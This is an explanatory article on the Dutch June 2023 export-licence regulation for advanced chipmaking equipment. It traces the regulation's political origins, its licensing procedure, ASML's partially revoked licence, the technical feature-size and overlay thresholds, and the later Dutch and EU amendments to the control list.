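# The Dutch Export Regulation of June 2023 on Advanced Chipmaking Equipment

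## Why the Netherlands made its own control list

The Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders (regulation on advanced production equipment for semiconductors) is a Dutch export control measure. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the minister for foreign trade and development cooperation, issued it on 23 June 2023 and published it on 30 June in the Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette. Since it took effect on 1 September, companies have needed a licence to send certain advanced chipmaking machines, and related software and technology, from the Netherlands to any place outside the EU. The annex to Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) covers the most advanced deep ultraviolet lithography machines, several kinds of deposition equipment and some accessories. Most of the argument about the regulation has been about China, which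 the text does not mention.

### The machines and their makers

Chipmakers build a chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Deposition adds very thin films of material to the wafer. Lithography uses light to print the circuit pattern on it. The machine shines light through a plate that holds the pattern, and lenses or mirrors project the pattern onto the wafer.

Shorter wavelengths of light print finer patterns. The deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines at issue here use light of 193 nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre, while the newer extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. Immersion DUV machines can print finer patterns than other DUV machines, but not as fine as EUV machines can. They have water between the lens and the wafer, which lets the same 193-nanometre light print finer patterns than it can through air. A chipmaker can make the patterns even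 finer by exposing one layer several times.

Very few companies make lithography machines. Dutch and Japanese firms together held more than 99 percent of the world market for lithography scanners and steppers in 2019, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an early 2023 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Dutch share belongs to ASML, a company in Veldhoven and the only maker of EUV machines. Immersion machines have a second supplier, Nikon of Japan, which Fortune (2021) called ASML's closest competitor. China's best lithography company, SMEE, had at that time only a prototype of its most advanced machine, a "dry" DUV model that doesn't use water as immersion machines do, and CSIS put it more than fifteen years behind.

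DUV machines were also one of the Netherlands' best exports and the source of much of ASML's revenue. Clingendael Spectator's *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy* reports that ASML sold €5.4 billion worth of them in 2020, almost €4 billion of that in the advanced types. It also puts Chinese demand for DUV systems at 34 percent of ASML's sales in the first quarter of 2022.

### The gap in the European list

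Chipmaking machines count as dual-use goods, a term for goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. EU countries share one list of dual-use goods that need an export licence, Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821. Annex I normally follows the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on which goods to control. Its members include the United States, Japan and Russia. Each Wassenaar member decides whether to grant a licence.

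EUV machines were on the Wassenaar list, so the Dutch government could already control their export. According to CSIS, it last granted EUV licences for China in 2019. Immersion DUV machines were not on the list. It covered lithography machines with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, and immersion machines use exactly 193. It also covered machines that could print below a certain feature size, but the formula for that size ignored repeated exposures, and by CSIS's reading this criterion did not cover immersion machines either.

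The obvious remedy was to change the Wassenaar list, since any change there would automatically carry over to Annex I. Schreinemacher told parliament on 8 March 2023 that the Netherlands would propose this, but that the proposal would probably fail (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, 2023). Wassenaar members decide by consensus, so Russia, by then under heavy Western export controls over its invasion of Ukraine, could block it.

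The Netherlands used Article 9 of the EU dual-use regulation, which lets a single member state prohibit exports of dual-use goods outside Annex I, or require a licence for them, on grounds of public security or human rights. It had already written this power into its Besluit strategische goederen (strategic goods decree), so the minister could set up a national list by ministerial regulation, without a new act of parliament. CSIS had guessed at a different article of the EU regulation, which covers goods that may be used in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their missiles. Article 9 suited the Netherlands better because "public security" is a much wider ground, and the minister did not have to tie each machine to a particular weapon.

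Schreinemacher wanted other EU countries to follow. Under Articles 9 and 10, the Dutch government would notify the Commission and the other member states, which could then adopt the same control. In the March letter, she doubted that many would do so soon. Few countries had such machines to export, and nobody had yet used the provision.

### Three aims and a "surgical" choice

The reasoning behind the list is older than the regulation. Schreinemacher laid it out publicly on 1 December 2022 in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2022), a letter to the lower house of parliament. Ordinary dual-use review, she argued, did not do justice to chips, which go into phones, refrigerators, vital infrastructure and weapons alike. The cabinet had therefore adopted an additional framework for chip technology, with three aims:

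- to prevent Dutch goods from contributing to unwanted end uses, such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction;
- to prevent unwanted strategic dependencies;
- to preserve Dutch technological leadership and Western standards.

Officials were to weigh each case against all three, and under the letter the balance could change over time. The March 2023 version added "long-term" to the dependencies and dropped the Western standards. Schreinemacher did not explain either edit. In November she had given some idea of what she meant by dependency when she asked MPs how far the country wanted to rely on one other country for its chips, face masks or raw materials.

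In the March letter, Schreinemacher turned the framework into a plan and gave two reasons for acting then. Chip technology had advanced, so exports the government did not yet control could now matter more for security, and talks with international partners had shown the need for extra measures. The controls would cover "very specific" technologies in which the Netherlands led the world, such as the most advanced immersion lithography and deposition. She called the choice "surgical" and wrote that the cabinet had targeted the controls as precisely as it could, to avoid needless disruption of supply chains and to take account of fair competition between countries.

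Derk Jan Eppink, an MP for the right-wing party JA21, tested that claim with a list of written questions. In her answers of 11 April (Eppink and Schreinemacher, 2023, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*), the minister said that the cabinet wanted to spare the supply chains for more ordinary chip technology, but would consider further measures if exports of that technology also turned out to harm security. She said the regulation would have no end date. She also addressed the risk that a machine might reach China through a middleman, pointing out that the systems are too large and complex to install just anywhere, and that staff from the Netherlands always help to set them up, which itself requires export licences.

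"Surgical" thus described the first controls and was not a commitment about later ones. Eppink raised this again in a committee debate on 6 July 2023, saying producers feared that their products would be next. Schreinemacher conceded that the scope of the controls could change. She said that adding new technology to an older model might suddenly give it a military use, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023).

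By the time the regulation appeared, the government had narrowed its public justification to security. In the explanatory note in the Staatscourant, the ministry wrote that the listed equipment is used to make chips with an advanced architecture, which can contribute crucially to certain advanced military applications. Buyers could use the chips to develop high-grade weapons systems and weapons of mass destruction, so the ministry said the government needed to check the end user and the end use before a machine left the country. The ministry also cited "other, significant implications" for the long-term public security of the Netherlands and its allies, but did not specify them.

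The note does not mention technological leadership, probably because Article 9 allows controls on grounds of public security and human rights but not industrial policy. It does not mention artificial intelligence either. Schreinemacher had mentioned AI in the letter of December 2022, but only to describe the kind of technology that new American rules kept from China. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch slap further restrictions on chip technology exports* (2023) listed advanced AI among Western countries' worries about DUV, but in the reporter's words rather than the minister's.

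### How much was American pressure?

American officials had wanted the Netherlands to adopt controls like these for years. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body to the US government, recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all move towards refusing China licences for EUV and immersion machines. On 7 October 2022 the US government acted alone, imposing broad restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

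CSIS warned that if the US acted alone, Dutch and Japanese firms could undermine its controls. American firms dominated some kinds of equipment, such as deposition, but Dutch and Japanese firms had enough related skill to fill the gap. With their help, CSIS estimated, China might recover in a year or two instead of decades. The US government therefore wanted its allies not to replace the American machines and not to supply China with advanced lithography. *Biden’s huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch* (Durbin and Madhani, 2023) reported, citing an unnamed source, that the US reached an agreement with both countries at the end of January 2023. Some officials preferred to call it an "understanding". The Dutch list of June fits both requests, most clearly in its lithography entry.

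Schreinemacher's answers to parliament over these months are guarded. Laurens Dassen, the leader of the pro-European party Volt, asked whether the US deputy commerce secretary, Don Graves, had urged her on 1 June 2022 to ban exports of DUV machines. She replied on 8 November that the conversation was confidential (Dassen and Schreinemacher, 2022, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). Dassen also asked whether she allowed for economic motives behind the proposed ban, and she answered yes.

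Two weeks later Marieke Koekkoek, also of Volt, told Schreinemacher that an "America first" policy was taking shape and asked whether it was wise to move towards the United States. Schreinemacher rejected that description and said any restriction would be a Dutch judgement about Dutch national security, according to *Vragenuur*, the Tweede Kamer's record of that day's question hour. She was also wary of leaving the negotiation to the EU, which might give away DUV technology to the Americans, and said that Dutch economic interests counted too.

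In December the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad reported that a deal already existed. *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Hammelburg, Sjoerdsma and colleagues, 2022) records that Schreinemacher and the foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, told two MPs on 20 December that no policy change was at issue "at this moment". The South China Morning Post noted that Schreinemacher was still saying in January that the Netherlands would not summarily accept American demands, but the agreement came within weeks.

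In a July committee debate, after the regulation was published, Frank Futselaar of the Socialist Party asked whether the cabinet would have taken this step without a direct American request. Schreinemacher replied that the government had talked with the United States, Japan, South Korea, EU members and the Commission, but had made its own assessment based on those talks and Dutch intelligence. According to the committee's record, she did not say whether the cabinet would have acted without the request.

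Her account has some support. The cabinet adopted the three aims on 18 December 2020, before the American commission made its recommendation and almost two years before the October rules. But it did not restrict immersion machines for more than two years after that, and did so only after the US government had acted and the three countries had held talks. The Dutch probably had their own reasons, and American pressure probably determined when they acted on them and perhaps how far they went. The confidential briefings to parliament may contain more evidence.

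In October 2023 new American rules allowed the US government to block exports of certain chip machines that contain American components, although the cabinet may have hoped that a Dutch list would keep decisions about ASML in Dutch hands. Three parties pressed Schreinemacher to stand up for the company more firmly, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch politicians angered by U.S. move to block ASML exports to China*.

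### China's objection and the "country-neutral" reply

On the day the regulation was published, the Chinese embassy in the Netherlands called it "an abuse of export control measures" and accused a "certain major country" of coercing its allies into containing China, CGTN (2023) reported. A day later, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that the Dutch had restricted the equipment despite frequent talks at various levels, and that China was dissatisfied, according to Xinhua's *China urges Netherlands not to abuse export control* (2023).

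The charge of abuse is also a legal matter, because World Trade Organization (WTO) rules forbid most export restrictions but make an exception for national security. China had already filed a WTO complaint against the American rules of October 2022, arguing that their security motive did not fit the exception. Schreinemacher relied on the same exception for the Dutch measure. She told MPs in July that it was no "blank cheque" and that a restriction had to be necessary, proportionate and as light on trade as possible. She said hers covered only a very small number of machine models. Keeping the list narrow was good trade policy and made the measure easier to defend at the WTO.

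When Eppink asked why the March letter never named China, Schreinemacher answered only that Dutch policy is country-neutral. She used the phrase again on 21 April in *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (Schreinemacher, 2023), after the Chinese ambassador, Tan Jian, had warned the cabinet in the press. She wrote that Tan was responsible for his own remarks, and that the government was discussing the measures with other countries, including China, and would keep doing so. She added that trade between the Netherlands and China had come to €73 billion in 2021 and that Dutch companies would continue to earn money in China.

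The regulation's text is "country-neutral" in that a machine on the list needs a licence whether it goes to Shanghai or to Texas. But the destination can still affect whether officials grant the licence. In the same answer to Eppink, Schreinemacher named the country of destination last in his list of what officials consider when they judge an application.

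## How the licence requirement works

The regulation has seven short articles. Its main rule, in Article 2, is that nobody may export the listed equipment from the Netherlands without a licence from the minister. The government can approve sales to China and has approved some, although news reports have sometimes called the rule a ban. Reinette Klever, a later trade minister, stressed to parliament in October 2024 that export control is not the same as an export ban, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen* (2024).

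### What counts as an export

Article 1 takes its definition of "export" from the EU dual-use regulation. According to the explanatory note in the Staatscourant, a company exports goods when it takes them out of the EU's customs territory, not when it moves them within it. ASML therefore needs a licence to send a listed machine to a factory in Taiwan, but not to one in Germany.

Article 2 covers exports "from the Netherlands". If a German company bought a machine and later sold it to a buyer outside the EU, it would probably not need a Dutch licence. Germany would have to adopt its own control, as Schreinemacher hoped other EU countries would.

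The requirement covers whole machines, specially designed parts and accessories, software specially designed for developing, making or using the equipment, and the technology necessary for those tasks. Technology here means know-how, which a company can export without shipping anything. The application form, Belastingdienst's *Aanvraag Vergunning uitvoer geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*, has separate boxes for physical transfers, such as on a memory stick, and non-physical ones, such as by email.

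The licence requirement also affects maintenance, because machines ASML has already delivered still need spare parts and software. The text of the regulation does not mention servicing, but Klever told parliament that the regulation had covered the export of specially designed parts, software and technology for servicing since September 2023. The foreign ministry repeated this in written answers to the current affairs programme Nieuwsuur, which the public broadcaster NOS (2025) published.

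Some parts need no licence. The ministry told Nieuwsuur that less advanced parts are often easy to buy worldwide, so controlling them would achieve little. Nieuwsuur replied that in 2024 ASML had sent one such part, used to set up a chip machine, to a Chinese military research institute, and that experts thought the machine could not work properly without it. The ministry would not discuss individual companies, but said that a part can be necessary for a machine and still fall outside the controls.

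### An application from start to finish

If ASML wants to sell a listed machine to a chipmaker in Shanghai, it must apply for a licence from the director-general of customs under Article 3. In practice, it applies through a customs team in Groningen called the Centrale Dienst voor In- en Uitvoer (central import and export office). ASML must give the destination and final destination, and the names and addresses of the recipient and end user. The recipient and end user can be different companies, for example when a trading firm takes delivery for a factory.

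Article 3 also allows customs to ask for the sales contract and an end-use statement, but the form requires both with every licence application. An exporter that has no signed contract yet can send a draft. An official authority, or a body it has authorised, must certify the end-use statement. In many countries the chamber of commerce does this. The exporter can omit the statement only if the buyer and end user is a government body and the contract already states the end use.

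On the form, the exporter also gives the machine's type and version number, its value, the quantity and the month in which the exporter expects to complete delivery. The Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) wants applicants to describe the end use as specifically as possible, for example as "production equipment for semiconductors" instead of "semiconductor industry".

By filing the form, the exporter declares that it has not applied for a licence for the same transaction in another EU country and that it will deliver only to the recipient or end user named in the licence. If it has reason to believe that the goods will not reach them, it must not export. The government therefore relies partly on the exporter to notice when a buyer plans to pass a machine on.

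The exporter also chooses between two kinds of licence. An individual licence covers one entry on the control list and one destination. According to the ministry's answers to Nieuwsuur, it applies to a specific transaction, and the product, value, end user and end use must be known in advance. A global licence can cover several entries and several destinations, up to a set amount of money. The exporter has to apply again after a year, or sooner if the amount runs out.

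Some global licences name the recipients and end users, and the government checks them beforehand. Others name none, which leaves part of the checking to the exporter. The ministry said it issues these only in specific cases and excludes military users and uses. The exporter must have an internal compliance programme, a set of written procedures for following export control law. In October 2025, 41 companies held 55 active global licences for China, but those figures cover all dual-use goods, and the ministry did not say how many were for chipmaking equipment.

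A company that is not ready to apply can use the same form for a *sondage*, or trial application. The contract and end-use statement are optional for a trial application, so the company can seek the government's view before it has a deal.

### The decision, the conditions and withdrawal

Customs receives the application, but the minister is responsible for the decision, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted in its summary of the regulation. By 2025 a state secretary had taken over the trade portfolio. The ministry told Nieuwsuur that officials can issue licences on the state secretary's behalf, and that the level at which they decide depends on the type of application and the final destination.

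Officials judge each application separately. In her March 2023 letter, published in Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), Schreinemacher wrote that they would consider the product's characteristics, its possible uses, the end user and the country of destination. They would use these to estimate the risk to the cabinet's three policy aims, which included Dutch technological leadership.

Later ministers described a narrower test. Geoffrey van Leeuwen, Schreinemacher's successor, listed the same four factors in February 2024 but mentioned only one risk, unwanted end use (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk* (2024)). Klever said security interests were decisive, although the government also considered business interests such as fair competition. She had not studied how granting or refusing particular licences would affect the Dutch competitive position, and said this played no role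 in the decisions. Ministers therefore seem to have stopped weighing technological leadership in individual decisions, or at least stopped mentioning it when they explained them publicly. None of the ministers said how much risk would justify refusing a licence.

Article 4 allows the government to attach conditions and restrictions to a licence. According to the explanatory note, these are expected mainly when officials need extra assurance that the goods will arrive and that the buyer will use them as declared. The ministry told Nieuwsuur that a global licence could, for example, exclude certain groups of end users or allow only medical uses.

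Under Article 5, the government can withdraw a licence if:

- it granted the licence on the basis of incorrect or incomplete information;
- the exporter has not kept to the conditions or restrictions;
- considerations of national foreign and security policy give it reason to.

The wording also allows for grounds that are not listed. The foreign and security policy ground is the broadest of those listed because it lets the government withdraw a licence when its view of the buyer or the wider situation changes, even if the licence is accurate and the exporter has fully complied with it. Article 5 does not mention notice or compensation.

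Changes to the control list have left existing licences in place. When Klever extended the list in September 2024, licences already granted stayed valid until their expiry dates (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp*, 2024). In November 2025 some of the equipment moved to the EU's list, Annex I. Customs replaced the Dutch licences for that equipment with EU ones on its own initiative, taking into account the time and value remaining on the Dutch licences (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025*, 2025).

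The last two articles, 6 and 7, only set the starting date and the regulation's official title.

### How much paperwork the ministry expected

The ministry expected companies to apply for 24 licences at first and 20 a year after that. It estimated the one-off cost to business at €188,000 to €334,000 and the yearly cost at €20,000 to €54,000, which is about €1,000 to €2,700 per application. The machines at issue in ASML's case cost €80 million to €90 million each, according to DutchNews' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024).

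These estimates of administrative work exclude any sales that companies might lose. The Dutch advisory board on regulatory burden did not select the proposal for formal advice because it expected only minor effects on red tape. The ministry expected the September 2024 extension to lead to another nine applications at first and five a year after that.

The number of licences is also a poor guide to the number of machines. Van Leeuwen told parliament that one licence can cover several exports while it is valid. He said the government had granted "a few" licences for China by February 2024, but he did not say how many machines they covered.

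### ASML's licence and its partial withdrawal

ASML's shipments to China are the clearest public example of the system at work. On 31 August 2023, as the regulation was about to take effect, an ASML spokesperson said the company had licences to ship restricted machines to China until the end of the year, according to Caixin's *ASML Says It Can Ship Restricted Chipmaking Gear to China* (2023), a Bloomberg report. The South China Morning Post also reported the approval. In a statement quoted by China Daily, ASML said the Dutch authorities had issued the licences it needed to keep shipping the NXT:2000i and later systems that year, and that it could meet its contractual obligations to customers.

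The same licence requirement applied in December 2023 and January 2024. ASML's permission to ship to China under it expired at the end of 2023, and the company did not expect the government to renew that permission. Several news outlets therefore wrote that a Dutch ban, or the full restrictions, would begin on 1 January, but the regulation contains no such date.

Part of that permission ended early. On 1 January 2024, ASML announced in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the Dutch government had "recently" revoked part of a licence for shipping NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines in 2023, which affected "a small number of customers in China". The statement does not give the reason for the revocation, its date or the number of machines affected. It also does not mention the NXT:2000i, so ASML may have kept its permission for that model until the end of 2023.

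ASML cancelled some shipments at the request of the Biden administration, weeks before its permission was due to end, Bloomberg reported in *U.S. pressured Netherlands to block China-bound chip machinery* (Koc and Jacobs, 2024). Unnamed sources said that Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, had called the Dutch government about the matter in late 2023. Dutch officials told the Americans to contact ASML directly, and American officials then asked the company to halt shipments already scheduled. The White House's National Security Council and the Dutch foreign ministry declined to comment. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the American intervention "hegemony" and urged the Dutch government to respect the spirit of the contract.

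Koc and Jacobs do not give an official reason for the request. They point out that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, released a smartphone in 2023 with advanced chips made on ASML's immersion machines, and that the cancelled shipments might have been meant for SMIC, one of China's leading chipmakers.

Bloomberg reported that the US government asked ASML to stop shipping, while ASML said that the Dutch government had revoked part of a licence. Both may be true, but neither account makes clear which happened first. DutchNews, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the Dutch government had withdrawn the licence under American pressure. That is plausible given Sullivan's call, but Koc and Jacobs describe a request to ASML and do not say that Washington asked The Hague to revoke anything. ASML said that it had recently talked with the US government about American export rules, but did not link those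 talks to the revocation.

Zeedijk, an MP for the party New Social Contract, asked the minister whether the Americans had requested the withdrawal and whether they had promised anything in return. Van Leeuwen answered on 5 February 2024 that the Netherlands was in regular contact with its partners about these controls and that the cabinet would not discuss what they said. He also refused to comment on individual licences. In general, he said, the government can allow an export, refuse it or revise an earlier decision after assessing an application.

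That last remark suggests that the government relied on the foreign and security policy ground in Article 5. Neither side has suggested that ASML gave false information or broke its conditions, and if the government had found such a breach, it would have had less need of American calls to explain its decision. But the government has not confirmed which ground it used. ASML's statement and Van Leeuwen's answers do not identify the customers, and neither the company nor the ministry released the licence or the decision to revoke part of it.

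## Which machines the list covers, and how it has changed

The 2023 list had six entries for equipment, one for related software and one for technology. It describes machines by technical measurements and names no model or maker, so working out which products need a licence takes some arithmetic and ASML's published specifications.

### The feature size test

The 2023 list covers a deep ultraviolet lithography machine only if it meets two conditions. Its minimum resolvable feature size (MRF), which measures the finest pattern it can print, must be 45 nanometres or less. Its dedicated chuck overlay (DCO), which measures how accurately it lines up one pattern with another, must be 1.50 nanometres or less.

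The annex in the Staatscourant gives a formula for the first:

MRF = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and a wider cone prints finer patterns. K stands for everything else that affects the result, such as the mask and how the machine lights it. The Dutch list sets K at 0.25, the physical limit for evenly spaced lines in a single exposure.

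ASML's immersion machines have a numerical aperture of 1.35, which gives 193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35 = 35.7 nanometres, so they easily meet the condition. ASML's TWINSCAN NXT:1470, a dry machine, has a numerical aperture of up to 0.93, which gives 51.9 nanometres, so it needs no licence. No dry machine at this wavelength could meet the condition, because a lens working in air cannot exceed a numerical aperture of 1, and even that would give 48.3 nanometres.

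The same arithmetic explains why the EU's list had not covered immersion machines. The *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1* (2022), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, shows that Annex I had the same 45-nanometre limit but set K at 0.35. An immersion machine then comes out at 50.0 nanometres, which is over the limit. To get under it, a 193-nanometre machine would need a numerical aperture of 1.50, which no lens working in water can reach. CSIS was therefore right that the old criterion did not cover ASML's immersion machines.

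The old figure was also hard to reconcile with what the machines could do. ASML advertises the 1.35 lens as printing features down to 38 nanometres, but Annex I rated a machine with that lens at 50 nanometres. The Dutch government corrected this by changing one constant.

### The overlay test

The overlay test distinguishes ASML's immersion machines from one another, because the older and newer models have the same numerical aperture and so get the same result on the feature size test.

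A chip may have dozens of layers, and each must line up precisely with the one below. Raaijmakers (2021) describes how ASML measures dedicated chuck overlay (DCO). The machine prints 49 marks in one exposure field of a wafer, then prints a second layer of marks, and a sensor compares their positions. "Dedicated chuck" means that the same machine prints both layers using the same wafer table. ASML's Bart Paarhuis told a conference that misaligned layers have less contact with each other, which raises electrical resistance, makes the chip slower and increases its power use. He added that overlay matters even more when chipmakers split a layer into several exposures, because those must also line up. The DCO limit therefore indirectly controls repeated exposure, which the MRF formula does not account for.

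ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci*, *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* and *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i* give specifications for the models in their titles, and Raaijmakers gives overlay errors for the NXT:2000i and NXT:2050i. The NXT:1980Di is a version of the NXT:1980i.

| Model | DCO (nm) | On the Dutch list from |
|---|---|---|
| NXT:1965Ci | 2.5 | not listed |
| NXT:1970i | between 1.50 and 2.40, judging by its later listing | September 2024 |
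| NXT:1980Di | 1.6 | September 2024 |
| NXT:2000i | 1.4 | September 2023 |
| NXT:2050i | 1.0 | September 2023 |
| NXT:2100i | 0.9 | September 2023 |

The 1.50 nanometre limit falls between the NXT:1980Di and the NXT:2000i, which differ by 0.2 nanometres. This matches ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023), in which the company said it would need licences only for the NXT:2000i and later immersion systems.

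The limit works only if DCO means the figure that ASML guarantees. When ASML (2015) announced the first shipment of the NXT:1980Di, it reported a demonstrated DCO of 1.2 nanometres, which would have put the machine on the 2023 list. The annex refers to a "maximum" DCO value, and ASML evidently took this to mean the specification, since it did not count the NXT:1980i as listed. The government later added a separate entry for machines above 1.50 nanometres, which suggests that it agreed. But a good NXT:1980Di can apparently match the specified DCO of a machine that needed a licence.

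### What the list added for EUV

Annex I already controlled EUV machines. The 2023 list repeated Annex I's criterion for wavelengths under 193 nanometres, but this probably had no effect, because the list applies only to equipment that Annex I does not control.

The list's real additions for EUV were pellicles and the equipment to make them. A pellicle is a very thin membrane, stretched on a frame, that keeps dust off the mask. Without one, a speck on the mask can print the same defect on chip after chip. EUV pellicles are hard to make because most materials absorb EUV light. A chipmaker without an EUV machine has little use for them, so this entry probably matters less for current Chinese production than for any attempt to build a Chinese EUV machine.

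### Deposition, and ASM International

The other three entries cover deposition equipment, and each concerns a different part of the chip.

Atomic layer deposition builds a film one layer of atoms at a time. The list covers machines that use this process to deposit titanium aluminium carbide, a metal used in a transistor's gate, which switches the transistor on and off. The metal helps set the voltage at which the transistor switches. To be on the list, a machine needed more than one metal source, including one for aluminium, and a source vessel designed for temperatures above 45°C.

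Epitaxy grows a new crystal layer that continues the crystal structure of the material below. The entry covers machines that grow silicon or silicon-germanium this way, with or without added carbon. Chipmakers use such layers in the parts of the transistor that carry current. They also alternate layers of the two materials to make gate-all-around transistors, a recent design in which the gate surrounds the channel on every side. The 2023 entry covered only machines with a chamber for cleaning the wafer, a vacuum or inert atmosphere between steps, and a growth temperature of 685°C or lower. The vacuum stops the cleaned surface from oxidising, and the low temperature helps keep the layers from mixing.

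The last entry on the list covers plasma equipment that can fill gaps less than 25 nanometres wide with a "low-k" insulator without leaving voids, which can cause defects. Such insulators separate a chip's metal lines, which run very close together. They let signals travel faster and with less power than ordinary silicon dioxide does.

ASM International, an equipment maker in Almere that specialises in atomic layer deposition and epitaxy, probably had the most at stake here. (It is now separate from ASML, which it started with Philips as a joint venture in 1984.) From September 2023, ASM needed a licence to export from the Netherlands any machine that met these descriptions. The entries are narrow, and did not cover atomic layer deposition machines for other films or epitaxy machines that only work at higher temperatures. The ministry wrote in the explanatory note that the requirement covered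 only a small part of the affected companies' product range.

### From Washington to The Hague

In October 2023 the American government went beyond the 1.50 limit. Its new rules covered immersion machines with a DCO of up to 2.40 nanometres bound for certain Chinese plants that make advanced chips. The United States normally claims control over a foreign-made machine only if American parts make up more than a set share of its value. For these machines it removed the minimum, so any American content was enough. ASML then needed Washington's permission to send an NXT:1970i or NXT:1980i to one of those plants.

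The American rule had an exception for machines that the exporting country controlled itself. The Dutch government used this exception on 6 September 2024, when trade minister Reinette Klever added an entry for machines with a DCO above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. The entry took effect the next day. ASML said in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) that it would now apply to the Dutch government rather than the American one for export licences for both models. It called this a "technical change" that would harmonise the licensing of its machines.

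That description is fair for the Chinese plants that the American rule already covered, but the Dutch requirement is broader. It applies to every destination outside the EU and every kind of factory, so an NXT:1980i going to Taiwan, or to a Chinese plant that makes simple chips, now also needed a licence. The Dutch government gained formal control over exports of these machines, but by adopting a limit that the US government had chosen.

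Klever's explanatory note in the Staatscourant does not mention the American rule. It justifies the new entry with almost the same military reason that Schreinemacher gave for the 2023 list, which did not include these machines.

The same amendment made some smaller changes that the note does not explain. It removed the redundant criterion for wavelengths under 193 nanometres and the entry for equipment that makes pellicles. It also lowered the temperature in the atomic layer deposition entry from 45°C to 30°C, which extended the list to machines with cooler source vessels.

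### The 2025 expansion

Klever's next amendment, which she published in January 2025 and which took effect on 1 April, was much larger. The number of equipment entries went from six to eighteen. According to the note in the Staatscourant, the ministry was updating the list in line with the latest technological insights. The new entries covered:

- **Inspection and measurement.** Systems that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on patterned wafers, and some that measure overlay to within 0.5 nanometres.
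- **Cleaning.** Machines that strip residues and copper oxide before a chipmaker deposits copper, and some that remove oxides or contamination without liquid.
- **More deposition.** Seven entries, including machines for molybdenum and ruthenium, for growing tungsten without a barrier layer, and for lining holes at least fifty times as deep as they are wide.
- **Throughput upgrades.** Equipment that raises the number of wafers a listed lithography machine can process per hour by at least 1 percent.
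- **Computational lithography.** Software that uses computer models to predict and improve how a pattern will print, where it is for DUV masks.

Several of these entries concern what a chipmaker does with lithography machines it already owns. Inspection tools help it find out why chips fail, overlay measurements help it correct the alignment, and the software helps it get finer patterns from the same lens. Schreinemacher had told MPs in July 2023 that new technology could make an older model more useful to a military, and the upgrade entry also addresses that risk. But it covers only upgrades for listed machines, which excludes a speed upgrade for an NXT:1965Ci.

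The amendment also broadened the epitaxy entry. A machine no longer needed several chambers with a vacuum or inert atmosphere between steps to be listed. A cleaning chamber and a low growth temperature were enough.

### The move to the European list

The part of the list that dated from 2023 became European law on 15 November 2025, when a new version of Annex I took effect. The European Commission had adopted it on 8 September. *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists new entries for lithography, deposition, epitaxy and EUV pellicles. *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains that some of the additions were controls that the EU's member states supported but on which the multilateral regimes could not agree unanimously. Adding them at EU level avoided the Wassenaar deadlock that had led the Netherlands to make its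 own list.

Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) includes a code conversion table showing that five entries moved to Annex I: immersion machines with a DCO of 1.50 nanometres or less, titanium aluminium carbide deposition, epitaxy, void-free low-k films and EUV pellicles. These were the only 2023 equipment entries left after the 2024 amendment. The thirteen entries still on the Dutch list were all added later, including the 1.50-to-2.40 class, the throughput upgrades and the inspection tools.

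ASML's immersion machines have therefore fallen under two different laws since then. An NXT:2000i needs a licence under EU law whichever member state it leaves from, so a German company that resells one outside the EU must now apply to the German authorities. An NXT:1980i needs a licence under Dutch law, which still covers only exports from the Netherlands.

The Dutch list does not appear to have changed again by early December 2026, but the EU has corrected its own text. The new Annex I entry had repeated the old criterion for wavelengths under 193 nanometres, which the Dutch had already dropped. Diario Oficial de la Unión Europea's *Corrección de errores del Reglamento Delegado (UE) 2025/2003 de la Comisión* (2026) replaced that criterion with "not used". EUV machines still need a licence under the older entry.

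### Was the line in the right place?

Schreinemacher called her controls "surgical", which implies that they covered the machines that mattered for advanced chips and left out the rest. That is plausible for deposition, since the entries describe particular steps in making modern transistors and wiring, but less so for lithography, because chipmakers could make advanced chips on the machines that the 2023 list left out.

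TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, began mass-producing 7-nanometre chips in spring 2018 without EUV, and it must have used immersion machines older than the NXT:2000i. (The name "7-nanometre" refers to a generation of chips, not a measurement.) Shilov (2018), in *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV*, reported that August that ASML had just started to ship the NXT:2000i. ASML's description of the NXT:1980Di also suggests that older machines can make such chips. The company sells it for volume production "at advanced nodes" and for repeated exposures, and compares it with the NXT:2000i.

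Huawei's 2023 smartphone is weaker evidence on this point, although people often cite it. Its chip showed that a Chinese company could reach about the same generation with immersion machines. But the phone went on sale days before the regulation took effect, so the chipmaker could have used any model that ASML had been free to deliver, including the NXT:2000i.

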